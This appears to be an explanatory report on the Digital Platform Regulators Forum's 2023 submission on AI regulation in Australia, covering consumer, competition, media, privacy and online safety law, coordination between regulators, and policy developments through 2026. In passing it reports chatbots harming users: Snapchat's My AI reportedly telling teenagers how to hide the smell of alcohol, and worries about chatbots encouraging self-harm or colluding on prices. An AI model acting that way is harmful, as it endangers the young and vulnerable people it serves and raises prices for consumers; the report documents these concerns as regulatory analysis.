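# The Digital Platform Regulators Forum's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI in Australia

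## Who wrote the submission, and what was the government asking?

In July 2023 four Australian regulators wrote a joint submission to the federal government on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They wrote as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), through which they share information and work together. They were answering *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) had released the month before. The regulators explained how the laws they already enforced applied to AI, and where those laws might fall short. Their main advice was that the government should look at strengthening existing law before it considered a separate regime for AI.

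At the time, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been public for about half a year. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) cited ChatGPT's impact in the notice inviting comments, and noted that many other countries were already looking at new ways to govern AI. Australia had adopted voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019 but had no general AI statute.

### The four regulators and their forum

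The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces competition law and the Australian Consumer Law, the national law against misleading conduct, unfair contract terms and unsafe products. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates broadcasting, telecommunications and some online content. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) administers the Online Safety Act 2021, which covers material such as child sexual abuse imagery, cyberbullying and intimate images shared without consent. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) administers the Privacy Act 1988, which governs how federal agencies, and most businesses with annual turnover above $3 million, handle personal information.

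These jobs overlap. For example, a scammer might use AI to write text messages that appear to come from a bank, and send them to people whose details leaked in a data breach. The ACMA enforces the rules requiring phone companies to trace and block scam texts, the ACCC runs the National Anti-Scam Centre, and the OAIC could investigate how the details got out.

The four agencies set up DP-REG in March 2022 to handle overlaps of this kind. In the submission, DP-REG says this formalised their existing cooperation, and compares the forum with similar bodies in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. ACMA (2022) announced at the launch that the members would share information and resources, build their regulatory skills and work on joint projects. Rod Sims, then chair of the ACCC, said in iTnews' *Australian watchdogs create Digital Platform Regulators Forum* that collaboration was "vital" while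 the agencies considered whether platforms needed further regulation. The ACCC had been examining digital platforms since 2017.

The forum has no legal power. DP-REG states in its terms of reference that it is "not a decision-making body" and has no bearing on its members' powers or functions. The terms create no binding obligations. Only a member, acting under its own legislation, can investigate a company, fine it or order it to remove material. The four agency heads meet twice a year to set priorities, a committee of senior staff meets every two months, and the role of chair rotates. Each agency pays its own costs. The four heads agreed on the text of the joint submission, but it bound neither them nor the government.

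The forum's remit also shaped what the regulators wrote about. Its terms of reference cover "digital platforms", which include search engines, social media, private messaging and online marketplaces, and the members kept that definition in DP-REG's later *Memorandum of Understanding*. Some of the laws the members administer, such as the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law, apply across most of the economy. But no member is responsible for medical devices, road vehicles or workplace discrimination, so the government had to look elsewhere for advice on the questions AI raises in those areas.

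### The discussion paper

Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, released the discussion paper on 1 June 2023, together with a scientific report by the National Science and Technology Council on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). In the media release for the launch, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic wrote that Australia already had some safeguards and that it was appropriate to consider whether they were "fit for purpose".

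The department took the same approach in the paper. According to the description that the policy library APO reprints, the paper's focus was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape" and any extra measures that might support the development and adoption of AI. The department surveyed existing Australian rules and recent developments overseas, but did not attempt to fully analyse every law that applies to AI. According to the four regulators, it also thought any response to AI's risks should start by asking how far existing frameworks already provide appropriate safeguards. The regulators therefore agreed with the department when they recommended beginning with existing law.

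The department defined its subject broadly. Its definition of AI covered everything from simple algorithms that follow rules set by people to neural networks, the learned systems behind modern chatbots. It also considered automated decision-making that might not involve AI. "Governance" included voluntary standards and business practices as well as legislation. The department left out the effects of AI on jobs and skills, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses.

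It asked the public twenty questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in full in *Mind the Gap* (2023). Three bear most directly on the regulators' reply. Question 2 was, "What potential risks from AI are not covered by Australia's existing regulatory approaches?" The department also invited suggestions for regulatory action to deal with those risks. Question 4 was, "Do you have suggestions on coordination of AI governance across government?" Question 14, the first of seven on method, was, "Do you support a risk-based approach for addressing potential AI risks?"

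Under a risk-based approach, the duties on a developer or user of AI grow with the harm the system could do. A company that uses AI to sort parcels might face no new duties, while the maker of a surgical robot might have to meet strict ones. The department had attached a draft of such an approach to the paper. The government later explained in its interim response (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, as *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, 2024) that the draft had tied high risk to "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts. Its two examples were surgical robots and self-driving cars. In the same group of questions, the department also asked whether such an approach should be voluntary or compulsory, whether it should bind developers, deployers or both, and how it could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, which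 have no single use to assess.

People who accepted the department's starting point could still reach very different answers. CPRC (2023), a consumer policy research centre, replied to question 2 that Australia's consumer and privacy laws were "very weak" compared with those of the European Union, the United States and Asia. If so, a review of existing law would find a great deal to fix.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran the consultation from 1 June to 4 August 2023, after extending the original deadline of 26 July. It received more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals. In addition, 345 people attended a virtual town hall, and more than 200 took part in roundtables.

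### Four terms from the debate

Much of the argument over AI law in Australia concerns two distinctions, one in how a law describes what it regulates and the other in when it takes effect.

Technology-neutral law regulates a kind of conduct or harm, whatever technology is involved. The Privacy Act, for instance, covers personal information whether a company keeps it in a customer database or uses it to train an AI model. The regulators valued such laws because they can stay relevant as technology changes. They cited the OAIC's guidance on data analytics, which applies privacy principles then nearly ten years old to techniques that had since advanced a great deal.

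Principles-based law sets a standard and leaves each organisation to work out how to meet it. A large bank and a mid-sized retailer must both protect the personal information they hold, but steps that are reasonable for the bank may be excessive for the retailer. A detailed rule, such as a requirement to delete a certain kind of record after thirty days, is easier to check and tells a business exactly what it must do. The regulators objected that detailed rules are rigid, may suit some organisations badly, and can miss others that the lawmaker meant to cover. They did not reject detail altogether, since the Privacy Act allows for codes that spell out its principles more precisely where that helps.

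The two qualities often go together, as they do in the Privacy Act, but a rule can have one without the other. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is technology-neutral because it applies to petrol and electric cars alike, but it is also very detailed.

Ex ante regulation imposes duties that apply before harm occurs. For example, a law might require a company to test whether users could make child abuse imagery with an image generator before releasing it. Ex post regulation responds after harm has occurred. Someone who discovers a sexual deepfake of themselves (a realistic fake image or video) can complain to eSafety, which can then help to have it removed.

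In practice the two overlap, because the threat of a penalty affects what companies do beforehand. A business that could be taken to court over a false advertisement has a reason to check its advertisements. But that threat does not oblige a developer to run any particular test or show the results to a regulator. This matters most when the harm is hard to undo, such as when an intimate image has spread.

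A technology-neutral law can also be ex ante, meaning it applies before harm occurs. A general duty to sell only safe products, for example, would cover both toasters and AI-powered toys. The regulators were therefore consistent in praising technology-neutral law while also raising the need for earlier oversight of AI.

### The submission itself

The regulators dated the submission July 2023 and publicised it in a joint communique on 11 September, more than a month after the consultation closed. Four people signed it: Nerida O'Loughlin, chair of the ACMA; Gina Cass-Gottlieb, chair of the ACCC; Angelene Falk, the Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner; and Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner.

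The submission has five parts: an introduction, a description of DP-REG, a statement on AI governance, an account of existing law and a conclusion. Of its 83 numbered paragraphs, 66 are in the account of existing law, which covers consumer protection, competition, media, privacy and online safety in turn. The statement on governance, which drew most of the attention afterwards, has only five.

The submission has no numbered list of recommendations, and the regulators did not work through the department's twenty questions. They said its purpose was to explain how they were working together to understand AI's potential impacts and how their regulatory frameworks currently applied to it. Their reply to question 2 is spread through the fourth part, and their reply to question 4 mostly describes the forum's own work. They did not directly answer question 14. They commended a "risk-based approach"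 in their discussion of the Privacy Act, but they meant each organisation's freedom to fit its privacy measures to its circumstances, not the sorting of AI systems into classes of risk.

The submission offers little policy advice and words it cautiously, often suggesting that the government consider something. Some of the advice repeats recommendations the ACCC had already made in its inquiries into digital platforms. The OAIC also sent the department a separate submission with more on privacy reform.

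The regulators set out their central position in paragraphs 3.2 to 3.4. They supported starting with existing law. Where that left gaps, they wanted the government to consider strengthening existing frameworks, partly through reforms already under discussion, "before consideration is given to creating a separate regime specific to this technology". They added that effective coordination, among themselves and with the rest of government, would be crucial.

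A government could follow that wording and still pass an AI Act, if it first considered amending existing laws and found that amendments would not be enough. In the communique, DP-REG (2023) put the point even more mildly. The members supported an approach that looked at how existing frameworks could be "utilised or strengthened", and they mentioned neither a separate regime nor oversight before release.

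Journalists and lawyers emphasised different parts of the submission. Government News' *Digital regulators stress ongoing role in relation to AI* presented it mainly as four agencies insisting on their place in the national response. The article quoted the sentence about a separate regime but left out the bracketed words about existing reform proposals, which showed that the regulators were partly asking the government to finish work it had already begun. Lander & Rogers' *Artificial intelligence regulation under the watchful eye of Digital Platform Regulators' Forum*, a law firm's client briefing, went through the submission one field of law at a time and described it as covering both existing laws and "the need for future laws".

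The business news site SmartCompany came closest to matching the balance of the original. It wrote that lawmakers should first consider how existing rules could expand, but that there were "noticeable gaps". It picked out two: some forms of price collusion between algorithms are probably legal, and eSafety cannot compel companies to follow Safety by Design, its voluntary programme for building protections into products from the start. The site overstated how well current law covers scams. It reported that existing broadcast regulations would probably cover scams carried out with AI, but the regulators had written that no specific law provided for identifying and blocking scams on digital platforms.

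## Which existing laws did the regulators say apply to AI, and where did they find gaps?

The regulators expected AI to worsen many problems they already dealt with. People ran scams, wrote fake reviews and shared intimate images without consent long before ChatGPT, and laws against such conduct should apply whether or not someone uses AI. In part 4 of the submission, DP-REG applied this argument to five fields of law, more convincingly in some than in others.

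### Consumer protection

The regulators saw two ways AI might lead businesses to breach the Australian Consumer Law's rules on misleading conduct. A chatbot could give shoppers false information that sounds authoritative, or a company could try to profit from the hype about AI by exaggerating what its own AI does.

A business cannot easily avoid liability under these rules by blaming its software. Treasury (2025), in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, explained that a business can breach the ban on misleading conduct even if it acted honestly and reasonably. A shop may therefore be liable if its chatbot says a fridge has a feature that it lacks. Treasury also considered a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot. The business would be liable for misleading its customers, but it might have a claim against the chatbot's supplier, because the law's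 guarantee of fitness for purpose also covers business purchases below $100,000.

In 2022, the ACCC obtained penalties against Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, because the site's algorithm produced results that misled consumers.

The regulators also found gaps in existing laws. The ACMA's powers over scams covered only services regulated under the Telecommunications Act 1997, which left out social media and internet messaging. Consumer law did not cover some conduct that is unfair but not clearly misleading, such as making a subscription much harder to cancel than to start. The ACCC had recommended an economy-wide ban on unfair trading practices.

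It also wanted an explicit duty to supply only safe products and services. Existing law lets the government ban or recall dangerous goods and set standards for particular ones. Manufacturers are also liable for safety defects, but businesses have no general duty to check that what they sell is safe.

Finally, the ACCC thought the law could set out more clearly how it applied to digital products. It can be unclear whether an AI product is a good or a service, and Treasury found that this uncertainty was a barrier to applying the law to new technology. The minister's power to order a recall covers consumer goods, so it may not extend to an AI companion app if the app counts as a service.

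The law on psychological harm is also uncertain. People told Treasury they worried about chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves. Courts have not yet applied the rules on safety defects to psychological harm, and the statutory definition of personal injury excludes mental impairment short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury thought a claim might still succeed in the right case.

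### Competition

The ACCC also enforces the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, which prohibits cartels and other anti-competitive conduct. The regulators worried that large platforms could use generative AI to extend their existing power. A company with valuable data can keep it from rivals. Reddit, for instance, had announced new charges to stop AI developers from freely training models on its public posts. A platform with many users can also favour its own AI products, or tie them to its other services, in ways that are hard to detect.

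The ACCC wanted codes of conduct for particular services to deal with this, and it was still asking for them in June 2025, when it released *Regulatory reform in digital platform markets is needed to improve competition*. In it, the ACCC's chair said that current competition and consumer laws could not adequately address some of the harms that platforms had created.

Collusion between algorithms is harder to deal with under existing law. If two petrol stations agree to let one program set both their prices, they have formed a cartel, just as if they had agreed on the prices themselves. But suppose each station uses its own program, and both programs learn that the stations earn more when neither cuts its price. Drivers then pay more, even though nobody has agreed to anything. The regulators thought that some collusion of this kind was probably legal. This is a gap because cartel law depends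 on contact or an understanding between competitors, and algorithms can collude without either.

### Media and information

Broadcasters' codes of practice require accuracy in news, whether a journalist or a chatbot drafted the script, but the ACMA had little binding law to apply online. The main instrument for digital platforms was a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation, which an industry association managed and the ACMA oversaw. Platforms that signed it promised safeguards against false content, including content that their recommendation systems spread.

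The regulators were concerned that AI could produce false articles very cheaply and in large numbers. A voluntary code does not cover platforms that decline to join. The policy group Reset.Tech Australia (2023) counted only eight signatories in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* and noted that Telegram was not one of them. At the time, the government was consulting on new powers for the ACMA.

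### Privacy

The Privacy Act requires an organisation that uses personal information in an AI system to tell people how it handles their information, limit what it collects, and let them see and correct it. These rules also cover personal information that an algorithm creates. If a supermarket's software infers from someone's shopping that they have diabetes, the supermarket has collected personal information about them.

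The regulators recognised that this protection is limited in practice. People cannot easily understand how a complex AI system uses their data, and the large datasets behind such systems make breaches more likely and more harmful. The regulators looked for solutions in the government's review of the Act, which had proposed a right to ask how an organisation makes automated decisions.

Salinger Privacy's *Submission re Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) argued that the Privacy Act's definition of personal information, though technology-neutral, was too narrow and no longer fit for purpose. It called for the Act to cover cases in which a company singles someone out and acts on what it knows about them without knowing who they are. It also proposed abolishing the exemption for small businesses and requiring companies to handle information fairly and reasonably, as well as with consent.

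### Online safety

All four complaints schemes under the Online Safety Act cover AI-generated material that meets the legal definitions, so a victim does not have to prove that an image is real before asking for help to remove it.

The Act also regulates how companies run their services. eSafety can require them to report on what they do to keep users safe, and it had issued 13 such notices since August 2022. Industry associations also draft binding codes, which eSafety can accept or reject. When search companies announced they would add generative AI, eSafety asked the industry to rewrite its draft search code to cover it. This is perhaps the submission's best example of an existing scheme adapting quickly.

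eSafety has since used the Act in cases involving AI. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay $343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of prominent Australian women online. Two months later eSafety announced that a British company had withdrawn its "nudify" services from Australia. These use AI to make a person in a photograph appear naked, and eSafety had formally warned the company about their use to make sexual images of children. Both actions succeeded, but only after people had used the technology to cause harm.

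### An illustration: the fake celebrity advertisement

A hypothetical scam shows how the laws fit together. A scammer uses AI to make a video in which a famous actor appears to recommend a share-trading scheme, then texts a link to thousands of people and runs the video as an advertisement on social media.

The text messages fall under the ACMA's blocking rules for phone companies. The Australian Government (2026) reported that phone companies blocked 41.1 million scam texts in the last three months of 2025. In 2023, no specific law dealt with blocking the advertisement.

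The Australian Consumer Law does not cover the false promise of high returns, because the promise concerns a financial product. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces similar prohibitions under a separate Act. ASIC is not a member of DP-REG, so the forum's members could not have dealt with the whole case under their own powers.

eSafety could help if the video were sexual, but an ordinary investment advertisement would probably not meet any of its definitions. The OAIC might investigate if the phone numbers came from a data breach. Most of this law is also of limited use against a scammer who is overseas and hard to identify. That makes duties on the companies that carry the scam more useful than another prohibition on deception.

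The government has since legislated such duties. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, banks, phone companies and digital platforms will have to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The ACCC will supervise the platforms, the ACMA the phone companies, and ASIC the banks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) put the maximum penalty at $50 million for each breach and noted that victims will be able to sue. Martin (2026) reported in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority is to hear complaints under the framework from March 2027.

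In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), twelve organisations called the draft rules and codes "weak and confusing". But the framework closely follows the regulators' advice by extending existing duties to more companies and covering scams whether or not the scammer used AI.

### Existing law first

In paragraphs 4.44 to 4.48, the regulators praised the Privacy Act because it is technology-neutral and so can stay relevant as technology changes. A law specific to AI has to define AI, and the UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a university centre on technology and law, warned that such definitions tend to become obsolete. The legal researchers Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung (2023) added in *Regulation of (generative) AI requires continuous oversight* that ordinary code can sometimes produce the same result as an AI system. A law limited to AI would not cover that code, even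 though the risk to the public is the same.

Paragraph 3.3 sets out an order of steps in which a separate AI regime is considered last. That order makes good sense for scams, because someone who loses their savings to a fake advertisement suffers the same loss whether a person or AI edited the video.

The drawback is that reform of existing law can be very slow, and the regulators set no deadline for moving from one step to the next. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 58, 2025-26* (2026) records that the ACCC had argued over the past decade that consumer law did not reach some harmful practices, especially in digital markets. AI companies released several generations of models in the time it took Parliament to ban unfair trading, which it did on 2 July 2026. The ban takes effect a year later, according to Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026).

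In paragraph 4.64, eSafety conceded that developers make many important safety decisions before they release a product, while its own powers generally apply afterwards. Through its voluntary Safety by Design programme, eSafety encourages developers to remove illegal material from training data, stop users from generating harmful content and make AI-generated images identifiable, but it cannot require them to do so. The regulators therefore said that the government should consider ex ante oversight.

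This is consistent with the order in paragraph 3.3, because the government could strengthen an existing law by adding a pre-release duty to the Online Safety Act, which was due for review. However, that would solve only eSafety's part of the problem. One AI model might power a chatbot, a recruitment tool and a medical device, and its developer makes some safety decisions for all three at once. A duty in online safety law would not necessarily apply to the recruitment tool or the medical device. This passage gives more support than any other in the submission to people who wanted a law specific to AI.

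### Submissions that asked for more

Several of those people also wanted to strengthen existing law. They differed from the regulators mainly in wanting AI-specific rules without waiting to see how much amendments would achieve.

Digital Rights Watch (2023), in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, supported fixing privacy, consumer and discrimination law, but argued that this would not deal with the full scale of AI's risks. It also asked for a standalone AI law modelled on the European Union's and a federal Human Rights Act. It compared AI with cars, which governments regulate through both safety standards for the vehicle and speed limits for its use. Most of the laws in part 4 resemble speed limits in that they govern how AI is used, while eSafety's request for earlier oversight was closer to a vehicle safety standard.

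Reset.Tech Australia objected to letting companies help write the rules. It pointed to the first draft codes under the Online Safety Act, which eSafety had rejected as inadequate, and to a 2022 poll of 1,502 adults in which only 21% trusted social media companies to write their own codes. It wanted regulators or lawmakers to write the criteria for high-risk AI, because companies that classify their own products have a reason to understate the risks. The four regulators' submission partly supports this criticism, as they reported that eSafety would write two standards itself after industry drafts failed to provide appropriate safeguards. But this also shows that the existing Act had a remedy for inadequate industry drafts.

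Greenleaf and colleagues, who work with the free legal database AustLII, offered the most detailed alternative, an "AI Framework Act" with four levels of risk, starting with only the most dangerous applications. It would require companies to label AI-generated content and to report their use of higher-risk systems. A small expert board would monitor the technology and recommend which systems to regulate. They suggested seats on it for three existing regulators, eSafety, the Privacy Commissioner and the ACCC.

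The consumer group CHOICE went further on enforcement, asking in its *Submission to the DISR* for an AI Commissioner who could seek civil and criminal penalties and intervene in the market when consumers suffered significant harm.

### What has happened to the gaps

In July 2026, six ministers and assistant ministers issued the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a list of five. It included a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety and dealing with potential harm in advance. It also covered further privacy reform and options for changing consumer law. The table gives the latest known position on each gap identified in the 2023 submission.

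| Gap in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams on platforms | Law passed. Most duties start on 31 March 2027. |
| Unfair trading practices | Parliament passed a ban in July 2026. It starts on 1 July 2027. |
| General product safety duty | No general duty. In June 2026 the government funded work on product safety, including duties for online marketplaces. |
| How consumer law covers digital products | Treasury suggested clearer definitions in October 2025. The government promised to consult the states. |
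| Algorithmic collusion | Not among the priorities of July 2026. |
| Voluntary misinformation rules | The government withdrew its bill for stronger powers in November 2024. |
| Privacy reform | Parliament passed a first round in late 2024. In July 2026 the second was still at the consultation stage. |
| Pre-release safety duties | The government promised a digital duty of care in November 2024 but had not legislated it by July 2026. |

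The ban on unfair trading closes much of one gap, but it does not apply to financial services. In Pearls and Irritations' *Finally a ban on unfair trading*, the consumer advocates Robin Brown and Allan Asher argued that this is the sector where manipulation can cost people most. They also wanted businesses to disclose when they use personal data to set a different price for each customer. The new law may cover some of this pricing, but a customer would find it hard to prove that a hidden practice had distorted their decision.

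According to Mallesons' *Australia's product safety laws play catch up with online marketplaces*, the ACCC still advocates a general safety protection for products, which consumer agencies recommended in 2017. Duties for online marketplaces would be narrower, since they would not necessarily bind a company that sells an AI product directly to its users.

The government has been less consistent about whether consumer law needs to change for AI. In October 2025 Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible, said in Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* that the law was strong enough and needed "only minor tweaks". Nine months later, in its July priorities, the government put Leigh in charge of examining new options on surveillance pricing and on AI agents that shop for people. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University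 of Technology, found the two positions hard to reconcile. Fraser also thought most of the five priorities were old policies that the government had delayed for months or years.

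## What did the submission say about coordination and regulators' skills?

Coordination mattered more because the regulators preferred to rely on existing law. When several agencies apply different laws to the same AI product, they need to share what they know and avoid working against each other. DP-REG made this connection in paragraph 3.4, where it wrote that coordination would "therefore be crucial". In their introduction, the regulators also argued that no single agency has all the expertise needed to handle some of the problems AI raises.

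Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, shows how one product can concern several regulators. It gained about 150 million users in less than two months after its release in April 2023. *Working paper 2*, DP-REG's joint study of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), cited reports that My AI had told teenagers how to hide the smell of alcohol. That is a matter for eSafety. A teenager might also tell such a chatbot about their health, which would concern the OAIC. If the chatbot recommended products without disclosing that their makers had paid for the recommendation, the ACCC might have a case too.

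The regulators' aims can also conflict. In the submission, they treated Reddit's new charges for AI developers as a possible threat to competition. In the working paper, they noted concerns about developers copying public web pages without the knowledge of people whose information appears there. A platform that blocks this copying might please the OAIC but worry the ACCC. Regular contact could reveal such a conflict early, but the forum has no power to settle it.

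### Working groups and joint papers

In July 2023 DP-REG had three standing working groups. The Codes & Regulation group worked to keep the members' rules consistent and build their regulatory skills. The Data & Research group helped the agencies collect and share information. The Digital Technology group studied the technologies that platforms use. The regulators described projects only for this last group, which was evaluating the risks of algorithms and writing the paper on large language models. They expected this work to inform the government's decisions on AI.

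The OAIC (2023) announced the release of both papers in November. DP-REG's *Literature summary* (2023) reviewed published research on algorithms that moderate content, recommend it or target advertisements. The strongest evidence of harm from automated moderation concerned people who already face discrimination. For example, some systems for detecting abusive language made absurd errors: the single word "Arabs" scored as 63% toxic, while "I love fuhrer" scored 3%. The evidence that platforms trap people in echo chambers was much weaker. The regulators acknowledged that much of the research was about the United States.

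The finding on discrimination was awkward for the forum because none of its four members enforces discrimination law, so better coordination among them would not have solved the problem. In the second paper, the regulators left out bias and discrimination because these issues cut across many areas.

In the second paper, the regulators wrote that they needed technical expertise to regulate AI without stifling competition, but that independent advice could be hard to find because the experts often work for the companies being regulated. They thanked seven outside specialists, six of them at universities, for help with the paper.

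The third paper, published in September 2024, covered multimodal models, which can work with images, audio and video as well as text. The regulators found that these models can use personal information to tailor content to very large numbers of individuals, which makes scams and propaganda more persuasive. In a summary of the paper, DP-REG used deepfakes to explain why its members had to consider the technology together. A single fake video can raise questions of online safety, privacy, misinformation and consumer protection.

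### Two practical problems

Most of the submission concerns harm to the public, but in paragraph 4.2 the regulators described two ways AI could make their own work harder.

The regulators already had trouble using their investigative powers to see companies' algorithms, code and other technical material, some of which is stored overseas. As more companies use AI, more investigations will depend on such material. The ACCC's case against Trivago shows why access to it matters. The site claimed to help people find the best or cheapest hotel deals, but its algorithm favoured the booking sites that paid Trivago the highest fees, and users couldn't tell this from the ranking.

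In their paper on large language models, the regulators added that the models' size makes them hard to audit and that it is difficult to explain how a model arrived at a particular answer. An agency that obtained a model's code would still need people who could test the model.

The other problem was that someone could use generative AI to flood a public consultation with thousands of differently worded submissions. Officials can quickly group identical form letters, but they might have to read all of these to discover that they make the same point. The regulators warned that this would strain their staff and make it harder to consider submissions sent in good faith. They cited an American article about the risk but no Australian case.

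The regulators did not propose a solution to either problem, such as a stronger power to demand code held abroad or a way to check who had sent a submission.

### What the regulators did not ask for

The regulators did not ask for money, staff or new joint powers in the submission. They listed "capacity building" among the forum's own priorities for 2023–24, and wrote that the forum could make a valuable contribution by continuing its existing work. They may have left out such requests partly because agencies usually seek funding through the budget, not in a reply to another department's discussion paper. But the department had specifically invited suggestions on coordination, so the regulators could have said what they lacked.

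CPRC's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a submission to the same consultation, was much more direct. CPRC argued that regulators usually act after people report harm, and that this works badly for AI because someone whose rental application fails may never learn that a biased system scored it. If nobody complains, the regulator has to look for the harm itself, which takes staff and technical skill. CPRC therefore asked the government to increase enforcement resources. 82% of Australians in its survey agreed that regulators should have enough staff and resources to investigate how companies use personal information.

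CPRC also wanted regulators to be able, during an investigation, to restrict practices likely to cause harm. Its example was facial recognition in shops. The OAIC was investigating the retailers Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys, but CPRC complained that in the meantime the public had to rely on the companies' good faith to stop using the technology. The Bunnings and Kmart investigations were still under way when DP-REG wrote to the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in 2024.

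CPRC expected some regulators to have fewer resources or less ability to deal with AI than others. It saw value in a government-funded expert or body that could coordinate discussions and spread knowledge among them. CHOICE's *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* likewise proposed an AI Commissioner, well funded by the government, who would work closely with existing regulators.

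### More specific advice in 2024

In the letter to the Senate committee, the regulators restated their 2023 advice and again called coordination crucial. They also listed what each agency was doing about AI. eSafety had by then issued 19 reporting notices covering 30 services. In notices from February 2024, it asked about generative AI in connection with terrorism and child sexual abuse. The ACCC was examining how generative AI might affect competition among search engines. Individual members ran the investigations and inquiries on the list, and the joint work consisted of the 2023 submission and research papers.

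The regulators were more specific in October 2024, when the government was consulting on mandatory guardrails, meaning binding duties for high-risk AI. DP-REG preferred to leave these duties to existing regulators under a common framework. It said this would require regulators to have better technical skills and the government to reduce barriers to sharing information between them, partly so that companies didn't have to duplicate work. The members saw value in joint enforcement and in cross appointments, in which one person holds positions at two agencies. They also wanted better coordination so that complaints about AI reached the right agency.

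The regulators were now naming things that the system needed, whereas in 2023 they had mostly described coordination as work they were already doing. They still did not ask for a specific amount of money or number of staff.

They also pointed to the impact of the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which has a dedicated chief executive and staff. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, the British forum began in July 2020 and, like DP-REG, is voluntary. It includes the regulators for communications, competition and data protection and, unlike DP-REG, the financial regulator.

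The British forum has used its staff to run shared services. Its AI and Digital Hub pilot gave innovators free, informal advice on questions that involved more than one regulator. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) reported the forum's conclusion that such a service can offer significant value to both innovators and regulators. According to DRCF's *News & Events*, the forum also received £800,000 in September 2025 for a "one-stop-shop" digital library of regulation. DRCF (2026) also plans a research lab to coordinate its members' research, and a review of regulatory measures for managing AI risks.

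This is some evidence that a voluntary forum can do more when it has its own staff and money. However, the advice service and the library mainly help companies understand the rules, so they provide little evidence about whether dedicated staff would make it easier to investigate a company or examine its code. The favourable assessment of the pilot also came from the forum itself.

### The 2026 work program and memorandum

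In its work program for 2026, DP-REG promised more skill-sharing sessions for staff and plans for a new series of panels with outside experts. It also said it would look for disputes between platforms and their customers that existing complaints schemes do not cover. The ACCC had recommended an independent ombuds scheme for such disputes in 2019. The members committed only to "explore" joint action, such as coordinating their approach to urgent issues or issuing joint statements.

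The program also included a memorandum of understanding, which the four agency heads signed between 28 May and 2 June 2026. AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) described it as "a tighter way of working together". Its main contribution is a procedure for sharing information. Under the memorandum DP-REG published, a member may share information if this would help another member regulate platforms, no law prevents it, and the other member agrees to receive it. An agency requesting information should explain why it wants it and who else might see it, and the agency providing it can set conditions on its use.

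Suppose eSafety is investigating an AI companion app and finds evidence that the company misled its subscribers about prices. eSafety could offer this evidence to the ACCC, provided the law allowed it. If the ACCC asked for the evidence, eSafety could refuse "for any reason", unless it had a separate legal duty to hand it over.

The memorandum creates no binding legal, financial or resource obligations, and a member can leave on 14 days' notice. It gives the agencies no new money or powers. DP-REG said in its announcement that each regulator would keep carrying out its statutory functions independently. The memorandum cannot override legislation that prevents an agency from sharing information, because only Parliament can change that legislation.

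The memorandum still has some practical value. Each agency has to name a contact officer, so staff at the other three know whom to ask. The agencies may also train staff together and lend them to one another, which could spread technical skills. But lending staff does not give the four agencies more specialists in total. If the OAIC lends eSafety its only specialist in a particular kind of AI, the OAIC has to manage without that person. The memorandum does not mention the cross appointments the regulators suggested in 2024, and provides only for "exploring opportunities" for joint action.

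It also doesn't give the regulators any new way to see companies' code. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reported that Julie Inman Grant, one of the four people who signed the 2023 submission, wanted online safety regulators to have stronger technical capabilities and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. In a statement marking 10 years as eSafety Commissioner, she argued that companies' policies and assurances were not enough to show whether their safeguards worked.

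## How did the government respond in January 2024, and what has it decided since?

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. It agreed with the regulators that many existing laws needed strengthening, but doubted that strengthening them would be enough. Since then it has considered binding duties for all high-risk AI, set them aside, and announced a separate regime for the small group of companies that develop the most capable models.

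### The interim response

Almost everyone who wrote one of the more than 500 submissions wanted the government to act on AI's harms, and most thought voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. In its interim response, as reproduced on AGORA, the government reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a specific AI Act. It gave no figures for this split.

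DP-REG's advice was closer to what the industry groups wanted, but the regulators were not asking for lighter regulation. Some of the amendments they supported, such as a ban on unfair trading practices, would have made many businesses change how they worked.

| Subject | DP-REG in July 2023 | The government in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Looked to reforms proposed in the review of the Privacy Act | Promised to implement privacy reforms |
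| Online safety | Wanted the government to consider oversight before release | Pointed to a review of the Online Safety Act and to new binding codes and standards |
| Misinformation | Relied mainly on a voluntary code for platforms | Planned new powers for the ACMA |
| Competition and consumer law | Wanted codes for platforms, a ban on unfair trading and a product safety duty | Promised to strengthen both laws for digital platforms, without naming particular changes |
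| Algorithmic collusion | Thought some of it was probably legal | No answer |
| Access to companies' code | Reported trouble obtaining it | No answer |
| Regulators' skills | Described the forum's own efforts | Listed no funding for regulators |

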